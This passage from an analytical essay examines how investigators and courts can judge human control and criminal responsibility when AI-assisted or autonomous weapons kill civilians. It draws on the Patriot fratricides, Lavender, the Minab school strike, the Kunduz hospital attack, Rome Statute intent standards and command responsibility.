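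Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted, and White's father said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. But according to Hawley, a later Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The criticism is persuasive because the tactical director had so little time to act. White's father said that the missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds, whereas commanders had days to think about their decision to leave automatic batteries one order away from firing.

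### What gets in the way

The Patriot inquiries had surviving control stations, crews who could give evidence, and victims' governments that wanted answers, all of which an investigation of the bus strike would lack. Even so, the public learned slowly what had gone wrong. In July 2003 the Army was still withholding details of the causes, while one of its briefings cited the "low reliability" of electronic identification, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Central Command took 20 months to release its summary on White's death, and the full Defense Science Board report is classified.

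There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since an enemy who knew how the Patriot classified aircraft could exploit it. But the Army also failed to share information internally. According to its September 2003 paper, Patriot units in different countries did not tell each other about the anomalies they had seen. Riggs reports that one of these units, a battery in Jordan, had seen false missile tracks before the invasion.

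Investigators may also depend on the manufacturer. Before the war, Riggs watched a battalion commander demand that a representative of Raytheon, which built the Patriot, explain the false tracks. The company's trainer could not reproduce them. If the software is proprietary, the manufacturer may be the only one able to run a proper replay, and it has an interest in the result. A ministry can reduce this dependence by reserving the right in the contract to inspect the code and test it with outside experts.

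Repairs can also destroy evidence. By December 2004 the Army had introduced software to improve how the Patriot identified and classified aircraft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Although crews needed the update, investigators still need the old version to find out what went wrong. If a system is retrained every night, the version involved in a strike may be gone by morning unless somebody has saved it.

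Machine learning makes the cause harder to find. The RAF board could criticise the Patriot's criteria because people had chosen them. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) points out that a similar error today might lie in training data and model weights, the millions of numbers a system learns from examples. Engineers can produce a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, but the map may be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced models' learned weights with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have been showing what the models had learned. If a heat map highlights the air-conditioning units on the bus, investigators should edit the image and run the software again to test whether the units affected the decision.

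Armed forces also usually investigate themselves. They have the expertise and the security clearances, but the officers who appoint the investigating board may have approved the weapon or set the rules. American legislators have sometimes asked for an outside check. GAO (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, reviewed the military's investigations after Air Force fighters shot down two Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) examined allegations that Army officials had hindered inquiries into a friendly-fire incident in the Gulf War.

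After the Tornado shootdown, British and American investigators shared evidence, and the board said it could not have built such an accurate picture without American help. The bus passengers died in enemy territory, where such cooperation is unlikely. Neither side could complete the investigation alone, because the passengers' government would have the wreckage and the surviving witnesses, while the attacking army would have the software, the test report and the commander's order.

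## Judging whether the human really had control

An inquiry that obtained the wreckage, the software and the commander's order would still have to decide how much the signatures on the documents prove. A signature shows who had the authority to decide, but not whether that person was able to. This matters most when software recommends the targets and an officer approves them with a click.

### Five tests for a reviewer

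Suppose an officer spends a 12-hour shift checking targets recommended by a decision-support system. The log shows that he approved 239 of 240 recommendations. If he took no breaks, he had an average of three minutes for each. To judge whether he really had control, a reviewer can examine the time he had, the information he saw, his understanding of the system's limits, his ability to refuse, and his workload.

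Three minutes may be plenty of time to check a target, or far too little. To find out, the reviewer could ask experienced analysts to check a sample of the same targets without hurrying. If they need 20 minutes per target, the officer cannot have checked most of his targets properly.

The screen also has to show something that could reveal a mistake, such as a recent photograph. A second database helps only if it is independent of the first, because two databases that draw on the same old record will contain the same error.

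To test an officer's understanding of the software, the reviewer can ask him which targets it tends to get wrong and compare his answer with the test results. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the Maven system identified objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may do better, but an officer would need to know about a drop like that.

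Rules usually give an officer the right to refuse a target. To judge whether he could use that right, an investigator needs records of how often anyone refused, what happened to those who did, and what the system did if nobody responded. The operator in the bus case had authority throughout the flight to cancel the attack, but he could no longer do so once jamming cut the link.

An officer can have enough time per recommendation on average but too little when the workload peaks. If 60 of the 240 recommendations arrived in one half-hour, the officer had 30 seconds for each, and he may also have been answering the radio in the tenth hour of his shift.

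A serious failure on any of these points can make the signature a formality. An officer with no useful image of a target can't judge it properly even in an hour, and five seconds is too short to judge it even from an excellent image.

The reviewer can also compare the approvals with the software's error rate. If 5 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, 240 of them should include about 12 mistakes. The chance that they include one or none is less than 1 in 10,000, provided the errors are independent. The officer almost certainly approved several wrong targets, but that does not prove he was careless, since the mistakes may have been impossible to see. An army could test whether officers can spot such mistakes by planting known ones in exercises, much as airports test X-ray screeners with images of fake weapons. If officers working at their normal pace catch only 2 of 20 planted mistakes,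 their superiors know before any real strike that human approval is a weak safeguard.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even an officer with enough time and a good screen may defer to the machine. Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most trials, the cadet then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively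 tested or still undergoing testing. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022, in Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

In the easier trials, participants could find the right answer by looking carefully. When the AI's advice was wrong in those trials, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Before adjustment, these switches occurred in 3.9 per cent of cadets' easier trials with AI advice (20 of 516) and 9.0 per cent of civilians' (143 of 1,592), counting all such trials whether the advice was right or wrong.

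This is encouraging for armies that train their officers, but the conditions were easier than in a war. The cadets were students earning a tiny amount of course credit, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The AI was also wrong about half the time, which gave them reason to be wary. Real systems are right more often. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may therefore be more likely than the cadets were to accept a bad one. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

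The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Giving more weight to a tested source is sensible, but it leaves the cadets dependent on whoever describes the tests, as the approving official was in the bus case.

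Kahn and colleagues also classify 44 per cent of the cadets' easier AI trials as "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, but that figure is probably inflated. The AI was right in only about half the trials, so the figure would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and so had no reason to change their answers.

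Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much more deference in experiments published in 2024. Participants watched images of enemies and civilians flash past, then had to decide from memory whether to strike one of them. A robot gave random advice, and participants changed their minds in most cases where it disagreed with them. The two results are compatible, because people mostly kept to the evidence when they could still see it and deferred when they had only a shaky memory of it. What was on the officer's screen therefore matters to a reviewer at least as much as the officer's character or training.

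Training can also be too short. In the nine-country survey, people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those who knew least were slightly more inclined to reject its advice. A one-day introductory course might therefore make officers trust AI more without improving their ability to judge its advice.

### Tracking and tracing

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that people now supervise systems whose pace and scale far exceed human capabilities, and that scholars have come to agree that "mere" control is not enough. The best-known attempt to explain what else is needed is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). It sets two necessary conditions, which apply to the people, software and rules together, not only to the officer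 at the screen.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. A system that meets this condition would have behaved differently if the facts had differed in a way that mattered to the people responsible.

A naval gun could meet this condition if it fires only at objects that approach the ship at twice the speed of sound, in waters where no friendly aircraft fly that fast. The gun's computer is not programmed to recognize civilians, but it would not fire at an airliner because airliners fly more slowly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of solution. In their example, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself.

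Their example of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on ordinary pictures but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. If the munition in the bus case was responding to roof equipment, it failed in the same way. The munition also failed in another way, because after the link was cut it would have carried on even if somebody in the army had learned that the road was open.

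The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. For example, a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system normally defers to it in a split-second emergency, so the pilot must exercise judgement before take-off, by checking that the system will allow a safe flight. A pilot who understands this and skips the check meets the condition, even though they could do nothing in the final second before a collision. They are responsible for the collision, just as a drunk driver is responsible for having chosen to drink.

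Human control fails when the necessary understanding is split between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will deal with them, and commanders who accept responsibility for the weapon but overestimate its abilities.

The bus case comes close to this. The supplier knew about the roof equipment, and the commander knew that she would answer for the strike. Whether tracing fails depends on what "in a position to understand" means. The supplier's technical manager had the test report and could easily have worked out that people would blame him for leaving the problem out of the manual. If that is enough, he meets the condition and is the person to question. If he must also have felt responsible, nobody meets it. The philosophers' example suggests the stricter reading, since their programmers "do not feel responsible".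 The looser reading is better for assigning blame, because under the stricter one a supplier could escape blame by being indifferent.

Meeting both conditions does not make an attack lawful. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and uses it for that reason, has meaningful control and is plainly culpable. Tracking also does not settle whose reasons count when an intelligence chief wants more strikes and a lawyer wants fewer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people can disagree about this. In war, IHL sets at least a minimum, because a system that does not respond to the difference between a school and a barracks does not track the relevant reasons.

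### Lavender and the war in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an account by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system called Lavender, which had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

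The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

If the officer's description is accurate, his approval fails the tests of time and information, because a person's sex is almost no evidence of whether he is a militant. If the army's description is accurate, the analysts may have had real control. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

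That would move responsibility up the chain of command without reducing it. An error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 names means about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and whoever accepted that rate had far more than 20 seconds to consider it. Both accounts could be partly true if some units hurried their checks and others used low thresholds.

An inquiry with access to duty rosters and the system's logs could see whether analysts spent closer to 20 seconds or half an hour on each name. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, the same task would take that person about 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of work.

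Neither account shows how many civilians died because of a wrong recommendation that a careful reviewer would have caught. The officers also told +972 that commanders permitted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, but the army says it assesses proportionality for each strike. If the officers are right, many of the civilian deaths resulted from a limit that people set, and better software would not have prevented them.

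### The school in Minab

The American strike on a primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is better documented. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). By late October the Pentagon had not published its own investigation, so most of what follows comes from unnamed officials.

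The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that it had separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database, according to Chennamkulath's (2026) summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day.

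Other officials blamed people instead of AI, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The two accounts are compatible, since people failed to update the record and the software passed it on. Nobody has established whether Maven made a difference. Even without it, the old label might have put the school on a list that planners drew up by hand.

To show that AI contributed, investigators would need evidence that slower planning would have caught the mistake, and some exists. Officers are expected to check old Defense Intelligence Agency targeting data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations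 too much. Planners had reportedly added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the preceding weeks, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. This evidence makes it plausible, but does not prove, that speed removed a check that would have saved the children.

Accounts also differ on what the reviewers saw. Semafor reported that people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the targeting platform carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored the warnings for "expediency".

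An inquiry would have to establish whether the warnings reached the reviewers before it blamed anyone. If no warning reached them, their approval was close to a formality, and the inquiry should focus on the people who maintained the database and designed the process. If the warnings were on their screens, the reviewers had the information they needed to stop, and the inquiry should find out who decided that speed mattered more. An official quoted by KEYT said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, so there may be fault in both places.

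Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. An officer who doubted a target would have had fewer colleagues with the standing to support an objection. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That criticism applies to the institution as much as to any officer.

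In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, and nothing in Bloomberg's account contradicts him. But this does little to establish whether the human really had control, because a person can make the final decision with only two minutes to decide, relying on a ten-year-old label without knowing that it might be wrong.

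Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times an automatic comparison with public maps, according to The Decoder. Such a check could well have flagged the school, but it would also make errors of omission more likely, because a hurried officer may treat the absence of a flag as proof that a site is military. Officers would need to know how often the check misses a school.

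### The moral crumple zone

After a disaster, such an officer may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The case of the USS John S. McCain fits the description well, because the ship's officers were dismissed while those responsible for its confusing touch-screen controls escaped punishment.

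After Minab, American investigators were to interview everyone from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). Interviewing this range of people is a safeguard against blaming those nearest to the harm for something they could not control. Sailors who launch a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, for example, normally cannot check what is there.

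Armed forces have long taken the opposite view, that whoever accepts a post accepts the duty that comes with it. A captain may be held responsible for a ship that runs aground while he is asleep. The rule is harsh, but it gives captains a strong reason to train the officer on watch, and it stops everyone on board from shifting the blame. Applied to AI, it would stop an officer who approved 239 targets from blaming the software.

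The two views conflict in a civilian case. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber's software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings, yet a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have watched the road, so it was fair to hold her accountable for not doing so. But the company faced no charge, and the crumple zone describes that part of the outcome. The operator in the bus case would have a stronger complaint than the driver, because he watched for as long as there was anything to see.

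The duties a person can fairly be given depend on what that person is able to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users must check in advance whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers must make this check possible. The officer with 240 recommendations has a duty to try to verify them and to report that three minutes is too short. If he reports it and his superior keeps the same pace, most of the responsibility for the next wrong approval moves to the superior. If he stays silent for months, he is at fault for the silence, but this is a lesser fault than killing the people at the address he approved.

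Rank also matters. A colonel who runs a targeting cell chose the career and can ask for more staff or a slower pace, while a 19-year-old conscript at one of the screens accepted the post when the alternative was prison.

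## Judging the criminal responsibility of operators and commanders

The conscript who stays silent and the colonel who keeps up the pace may both deserve blame, but neither has necessarily committed a crime. To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove that the person did something the law prohibits and had the mental element the crime requires. Prosecutions over attacks usually fail on the mental element, because soldiers who kill civilians by mistake did not intend to kill civilians.

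The best-known list of war crimes is in the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The ICC takes a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined it. Soldiers who face trial usually do so in their own country, often before a military court.

### The prohibited act

Two crimes in the statute matter most for autonomous weapons. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. The other is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage expected.

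The crime of attacking civilians depends on where the attacker directs the attack, not on where the weapon lands. The brigade commander in the bus case directed her attack at enemy radars, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that she directed it at the passengers. If she had released a munition that attacked vehicles more or less at random, judges might infer that civilians were the object of her attack. But *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) points out that neither the Rome Statute nor Additional Protocol I defines a separate crime of indiscriminate attack. It is therefore unclear how erratic a weapon must be before launching it counts as attacking civilians.

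Under the Rome Statute, an unlawful attack can be a crime even if it hurts nobody. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, treats such an attack as a war crime only if it causes death or injury. With an autonomous weapon, proving causation may require explaining why the software chose its target. A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, which applies the Rome Statute, could concentrate on what the commander knew instead.

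The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) lists launching an excessive attack as a crime only for wars between states. In civil wars and other conflicts with armed groups, a commander who knowingly accepts hugely disproportionate civilian deaths breaks international humanitarian law, but the ICC can't try her for that particular crime.

The statute covers people who commit a crime, order it or deliberately help with it. In the bus case, the likely candidates are the commander who ordered the launch and the operator who carried it out. Obedience would excuse the operator only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to send a munition against military radars is not manifestly unlawful, so he would probably meet all three conditions even if the order turned out to be unlawful.

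The operator's legal position would be weaker if jamming had not cut the link and he had watched the bus on his screen for ten seconds, recognised it, and not pressed "cancel". Bo and colleagues describe the law on such omissions as unsettled. Additional Protocol I obliges states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so, but the delegates who negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. A prosecutor could argue that the launch and the ten seconds were one continuous attack, which became intentional once the operator saw the bus and let the attack continue. That argument is plausible, but no court has tested it in a case involving an autonomous weapon.

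Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself. The commander's decision not to send the reconnaissance drone might have breached IHL, but a prosecutor could use it only as evidence of something worse, such as indifference to whether the road was full of civilians.

### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 of the statute sets "intent and knowledge" as the required mental element for any crime whose definition does not provide otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists.

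Lawyers call the two forms of intent direct and indirect. A commander who sets a munition to attack buses has direct intent. Indirect intent would apply to a commander who wants only to destroy a radar parked in a bus station but is practically certain that the munition will dive at the buses instead.

Recklessness and negligence are lesser degrees of fault than intent. A reckless person sees a risk and takes it without a good enough reason. Many European legal systems have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, in which the person foresees the harm and accepts it. A negligent person does not see a risk that a careful person would have seen. Article 30 mentions only intent and knowledge, and many scholars have concluded that it generally excludes recklessness, according to Bo and colleagues. Whether it also excludes *dolus eventualis* remains disputed. Under another article of the statute,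 judges must resolve ambiguity in a crime's definition in favour of the accused, which gives the defence an advantage in that dispute.

A person is guilty of launching an excessive attack only if they knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which helps judges interpret the statute, adds that the accused must have made that value judgement, based on the information available at the time. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon without weighing the likely deaths, because she assumes that the software will avoid civilians, may therefore not be guilty, although she would be if she had weighed them, seen that they were excessive and launched anyway.

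An honest mistake usually leads to acquittal. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required mental element. The mistake need not be reasonable. If the commander truly believed that the road was empty, she did not know that civilians would die, even if her grounds were poor. But the weaker her grounds, the harder it will be for her to persuade the judges that she believed it.

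A pure malfunction is an even clearer case. If a damaged camera sent the munition into the bus, nobody in the army intended the harm or knew of it. A commander also does not have to check every component herself. Bo and colleagues argue that users of a weapon may assume that the people who developed, tested and reviewed it acted in good faith. The same reasoning can count against a user who ignores those people's written instructions. If the manual limits a munition to areas without civilian traffic and a commander sends it over a market, the manual helps to prove that she knew what would happen.

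The crimes concern particular attacks, so a general is not guilty merely for knowing that some attack among many will kill civilians by mistake. If an army launches a munition thousands of times and testers cannot rule out an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the general may be practically certain that this will happen. Article 30, read literally, might seem to cover that certainty, but the general does not know of any particular attack in which civilians will die. If statistical certainty were enough, every long artillery campaign would be a war crime, because some shells always go astray.

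Proving knowledge is also harder when a machine stands between the person and the victims. A commander who wants to kill civilians could pick a weapon known for confusing civilian vehicles with military ones, and blame the software afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) notes that operators and programmers both give a robot something like orders, so each can try to shift the blame to the other. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* warns of an accountability vacuum, partly because it may be difficult to trace who programmed, activated or authorised an attack. Good records would make tracing easier, but they would not solve the accountability problem if they showed that everyone involved made an honest mistake.

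### Recklessness and the Galić judgment

Additional Protocol I instead requires that its war crimes of unlawful attack be committed "wilfully". The ICRC's 1987 commentary, as quoted by Crimes of War, explains that this includes someone who "accepts the possibility" of a result without being certain of it. Ordinary negligence is not enough for a crime, though it may justify disciplinary action.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY, adopted this reading in its December 2003 trial judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. The judges convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians, and held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence. Appeals judges later repeated the point in other cases. In a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, they said attackers may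 direct violence against civilians either deliberately or "through recklessness".

Whether a crime requires intent or only recklessness could decide a case involving autonomous weapons. Someone who launches a munition knowing that it may well attack civilians, but hoping that it won't, probably lacks the intent required by Article 30. If recklessness is enough, the same person may be guilty. But Additional Protocol I still requires *knowledge* that an attack will cause excessive civilian harm, so recklessness could support a charge of attacking civilians but not a charge of launching a disproportionate attack.

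Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, argues that the Galić standard has little support. Cox, a former legal adviser in the US Army, points out that the trial judges relied only on the ICRC's commentary and accepted its explanation without discussion. The commentary relied partly on its own treatment of another article, which protects prisoners and others in an enemy's power. Cox thinks the comparison fails because a guard normally has no reason to use force against a prisoner, so risking the prisoner's life is hard to excuse. A soldier in battle has to use force, often with poor information about who is there. Cox warns that if recklessness were enough in battle, many accidents would rank among the gravest violations of international law, and any state able to do so could prosecute them.

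The criticism of the judges' reasoning is convincing, but the contrast between prisons and battlefields is less so, because recklessness means taking an *unjustified* risk. A court can consider the confusion of battle when it decides whether a risk was justified, and acquit a soldier who had to act quickly with little information.

Cox argues that, on the facts, none of the ICTY judgments that adopted the Galić standard needed to rely on recklessness to convict anyone of an unlawful attack. Galić's forces attacked Sarajevo's civilians for almost two years, so his case is poor evidence of how judges would treat one bad decision. A commander tried for recklessly launching an autonomous weapon could be the first whose verdict depends on whether recklessness is enough.

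### The hospital in Kunduz

Even without AI, a prosecutor lacks much of what they need when a killing was a mistake, as an attack in Afghanistan shows. Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. US Central Command published its inquiry in April 2016.

The aircraft's target was a building several hundred metres away that Taliban fighters had reportedly seized. According to the inquiry, the crew had taken off early for what they thought was an emergency, without a full briefing and without the list of protected sites loaded on board. Equipment for sending video and data failed in flight. After a missile threat forced the aircraft away from its planned position, the target's coordinates pointed the crew's sensors at an open field. The crew looked for a building that matched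 the description they had received by radio, and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

The attack could still have been prevented or cut short. The crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing, but staff there did not notice that they were on the list of protected sites. MSF telephoned about ten minutes into the attack, and the firing lasted roughly half an hour.

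The inquiry concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures ranging from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command. Nobody faced a criminal charge. General Joseph Votel, who then led Central Command, said that the term "war crime" is usually reserved for intentional acts and that none of those involved had known they were firing on a hospital.

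That explanation depends on the legal standard. Cox's article opens with a letter that Human Rights Watch sent to the US defence secretary in December 2015, before the inquiry came out, which said that people who commit serious violations "intentionally or recklessly" are responsible for war crimes. Under the Galić standard, prosecutors should at least have asked whether anyone on the aircraft or at headquarters had realised that the building might be protected and continued anyway. The wandering coordinates gave the crew a reason for doubt, but they do not prove that anyone doubted. If no one realised that the building might be protected, the fault was negligence, however terrible the result.

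The ICC would not have made a conviction much easier either. It could in principle examine crimes committed in Afghanistan, because the country had joined the Rome Statute. But the war was not between two states, so the crime of launching an excessive attack did not apply. The crimes of attacking civilians and attacking hospitals did apply, but both require intent.

Humans made the decisions that led to the avoidable strike on the hospital in Kunduz, and nobody was charged, so a lack of charges after such a disaster is not unique to autonomous weapons. But these weapons could make it more common. After the strike, investigators could ask each crew member what they had seen and thought. If a munition had lost its link and then chosen the hospital by itself, nobody would have looked at the building, and a prosecutor could not have found a moment when someone doubted the target.

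The UN mission found that the Minab strike was probably a war crime, but it used the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's, and it did not identify a guilty person. To convict a planner, a prosecutor would need to show what that planner believed about the old targeting record. If the reported warnings to re-verify the record did appear on the planner's screen, the prosecutor could conceivably argue recklessness. Arguing intent would require evidence that the planner knew the building was a school.

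### Military offences

Armed forces can punish carelessness even when it does not amount to a war crime. In the United States, dereliction of duty is an offence under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for service members. A prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. The American court-martial manual, as quoted by Bo and colleagues, defines simple negligence as the lack of the care a "reasonably careful person" would have shown. The code also covers some negligent killings.

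Dereliction suits AI failures because it can apply to an officer who approves targets without looking at them, even if every target turns out to be lawful. It can also apply to friendly fire, which is not usually a war crime. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar and killed four of them. The Air Force first charged him with manslaughter, among other offences, but a general later found him guilty of dereliction in a disciplinary proceeding, reprimanded him and docked about $5,700 of his pay.

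That outcome also shows why victims' families may not regard such a finding as justice. The penalty was small, and officers from the pilot's own service decided it. A court-martial is more public, but conviction is uncertain, especially when the defendant can point to many others who contributed to the failure. After American fighters shot down two Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the Air Force court-martialled only one officer, Captain Jim Wang, who had led a team aboard a radar aircraft. The jury acquitted him of dereliction.

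Dereliction also requires a duty set beforehand. A commander who relies on day-old intelligence has not neglected her duty if standing orders allow it. But if the orders require a check within six hours of launching a munition that cannot be recalled, a prosecutor can compare her conduct with the rule. Even then, Bo and colleagues warn, automation bias and a badly designed interface may make negligence hard to prove, because they can stop the user from noticing the risk. A lawyer defending the officer who approved 239 of 240 targets would call the interface's designer as a witness to help show this.

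### Command responsibility

People often suggest command responsibility as the answer, because it allows a court to convict superiors for crimes they did not order. Under Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander is liable when four conditions hold:

- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise control properly.
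- The commander knew of the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known that the forces were committing it or about to commit it.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

Civilian superiors, such as officials in a defence ministry, are liable only if they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crime. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I oblige states to make commanders prevent crimes by their subordinates and act against the offenders. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute used the standard "had reason to know". The tribunal's judges took this to mean that the superior must already have some alarming information, whereas "should have known" can also cover a commander who would have found out by doing the job properly.

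The doctrine applies as usual when a *person* uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. Suppose an operator deliberately draws a munition's search area around a refugee camp. If his commander sees the settings and does nothing, or learns of the attack later and fails to report it, she is liable. The munition's autonomy does not affect her liability, because the operator is her subordinate and he has committed a crime.

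Command responsibility is difficult to apply when no person below the commander has committed a crime. Some writers have compared a highly autonomous weapon to a soldier under command. Human Rights Watch accepts the comparison for the sake of argument and finds four obstacles to holding the commander liable. A robot cannot form criminal intent, so it cannot commit the crime that the commander's liability depends on. The commander may have no warning of what the robot will do. She may be unable to stop it in time, and punishing it afterwards would be pointless. If communications fail or the robot acts too fast, she may not have effective control.

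The obstacle of intent is decisive on its own, because a malfunctioning weapon, like a malfunctioning lorry, cannot form criminal intent. The other obstacles depend on the weapon's design. Bo and colleagues cite a proposal by the lawyers Buchan and Tsagourias under which a commander keeps effective control of an autonomous cyber weapon if she can monitor it in real time, correct it and abort its mission. The munition in the bus case would have met most of these conditions for 50 minutes, after which it would have failed the test.

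Human Rights Watch also asks whether a crime-like act by one robot would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. It should if the robots run identical software, because every copy of a program that mistakes air-conditioning units for radars will make the same mistake, whereas a soldier who shoots a prisoner reveals little about the next soldier. If one brigade's munition hits a bus, every commander who hears about it has been warned, and any later launch over a bus route becomes much harder to excuse.

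But this warning is better evidence of a commander's own guilt than of her failure to supervise a machine. She chooses the weapon, the target type, the area and the time, so a court can treat the munition as her weapon and charge her directly with committing or ordering an unlawful attack. Human Rights Watch replies that direct responsibility doesn't close the accountability gap, because prosecutors must still prove she intended the crime. That is true, so the obstacle to convicting her is the mental element rather than the lack of a subordinate.

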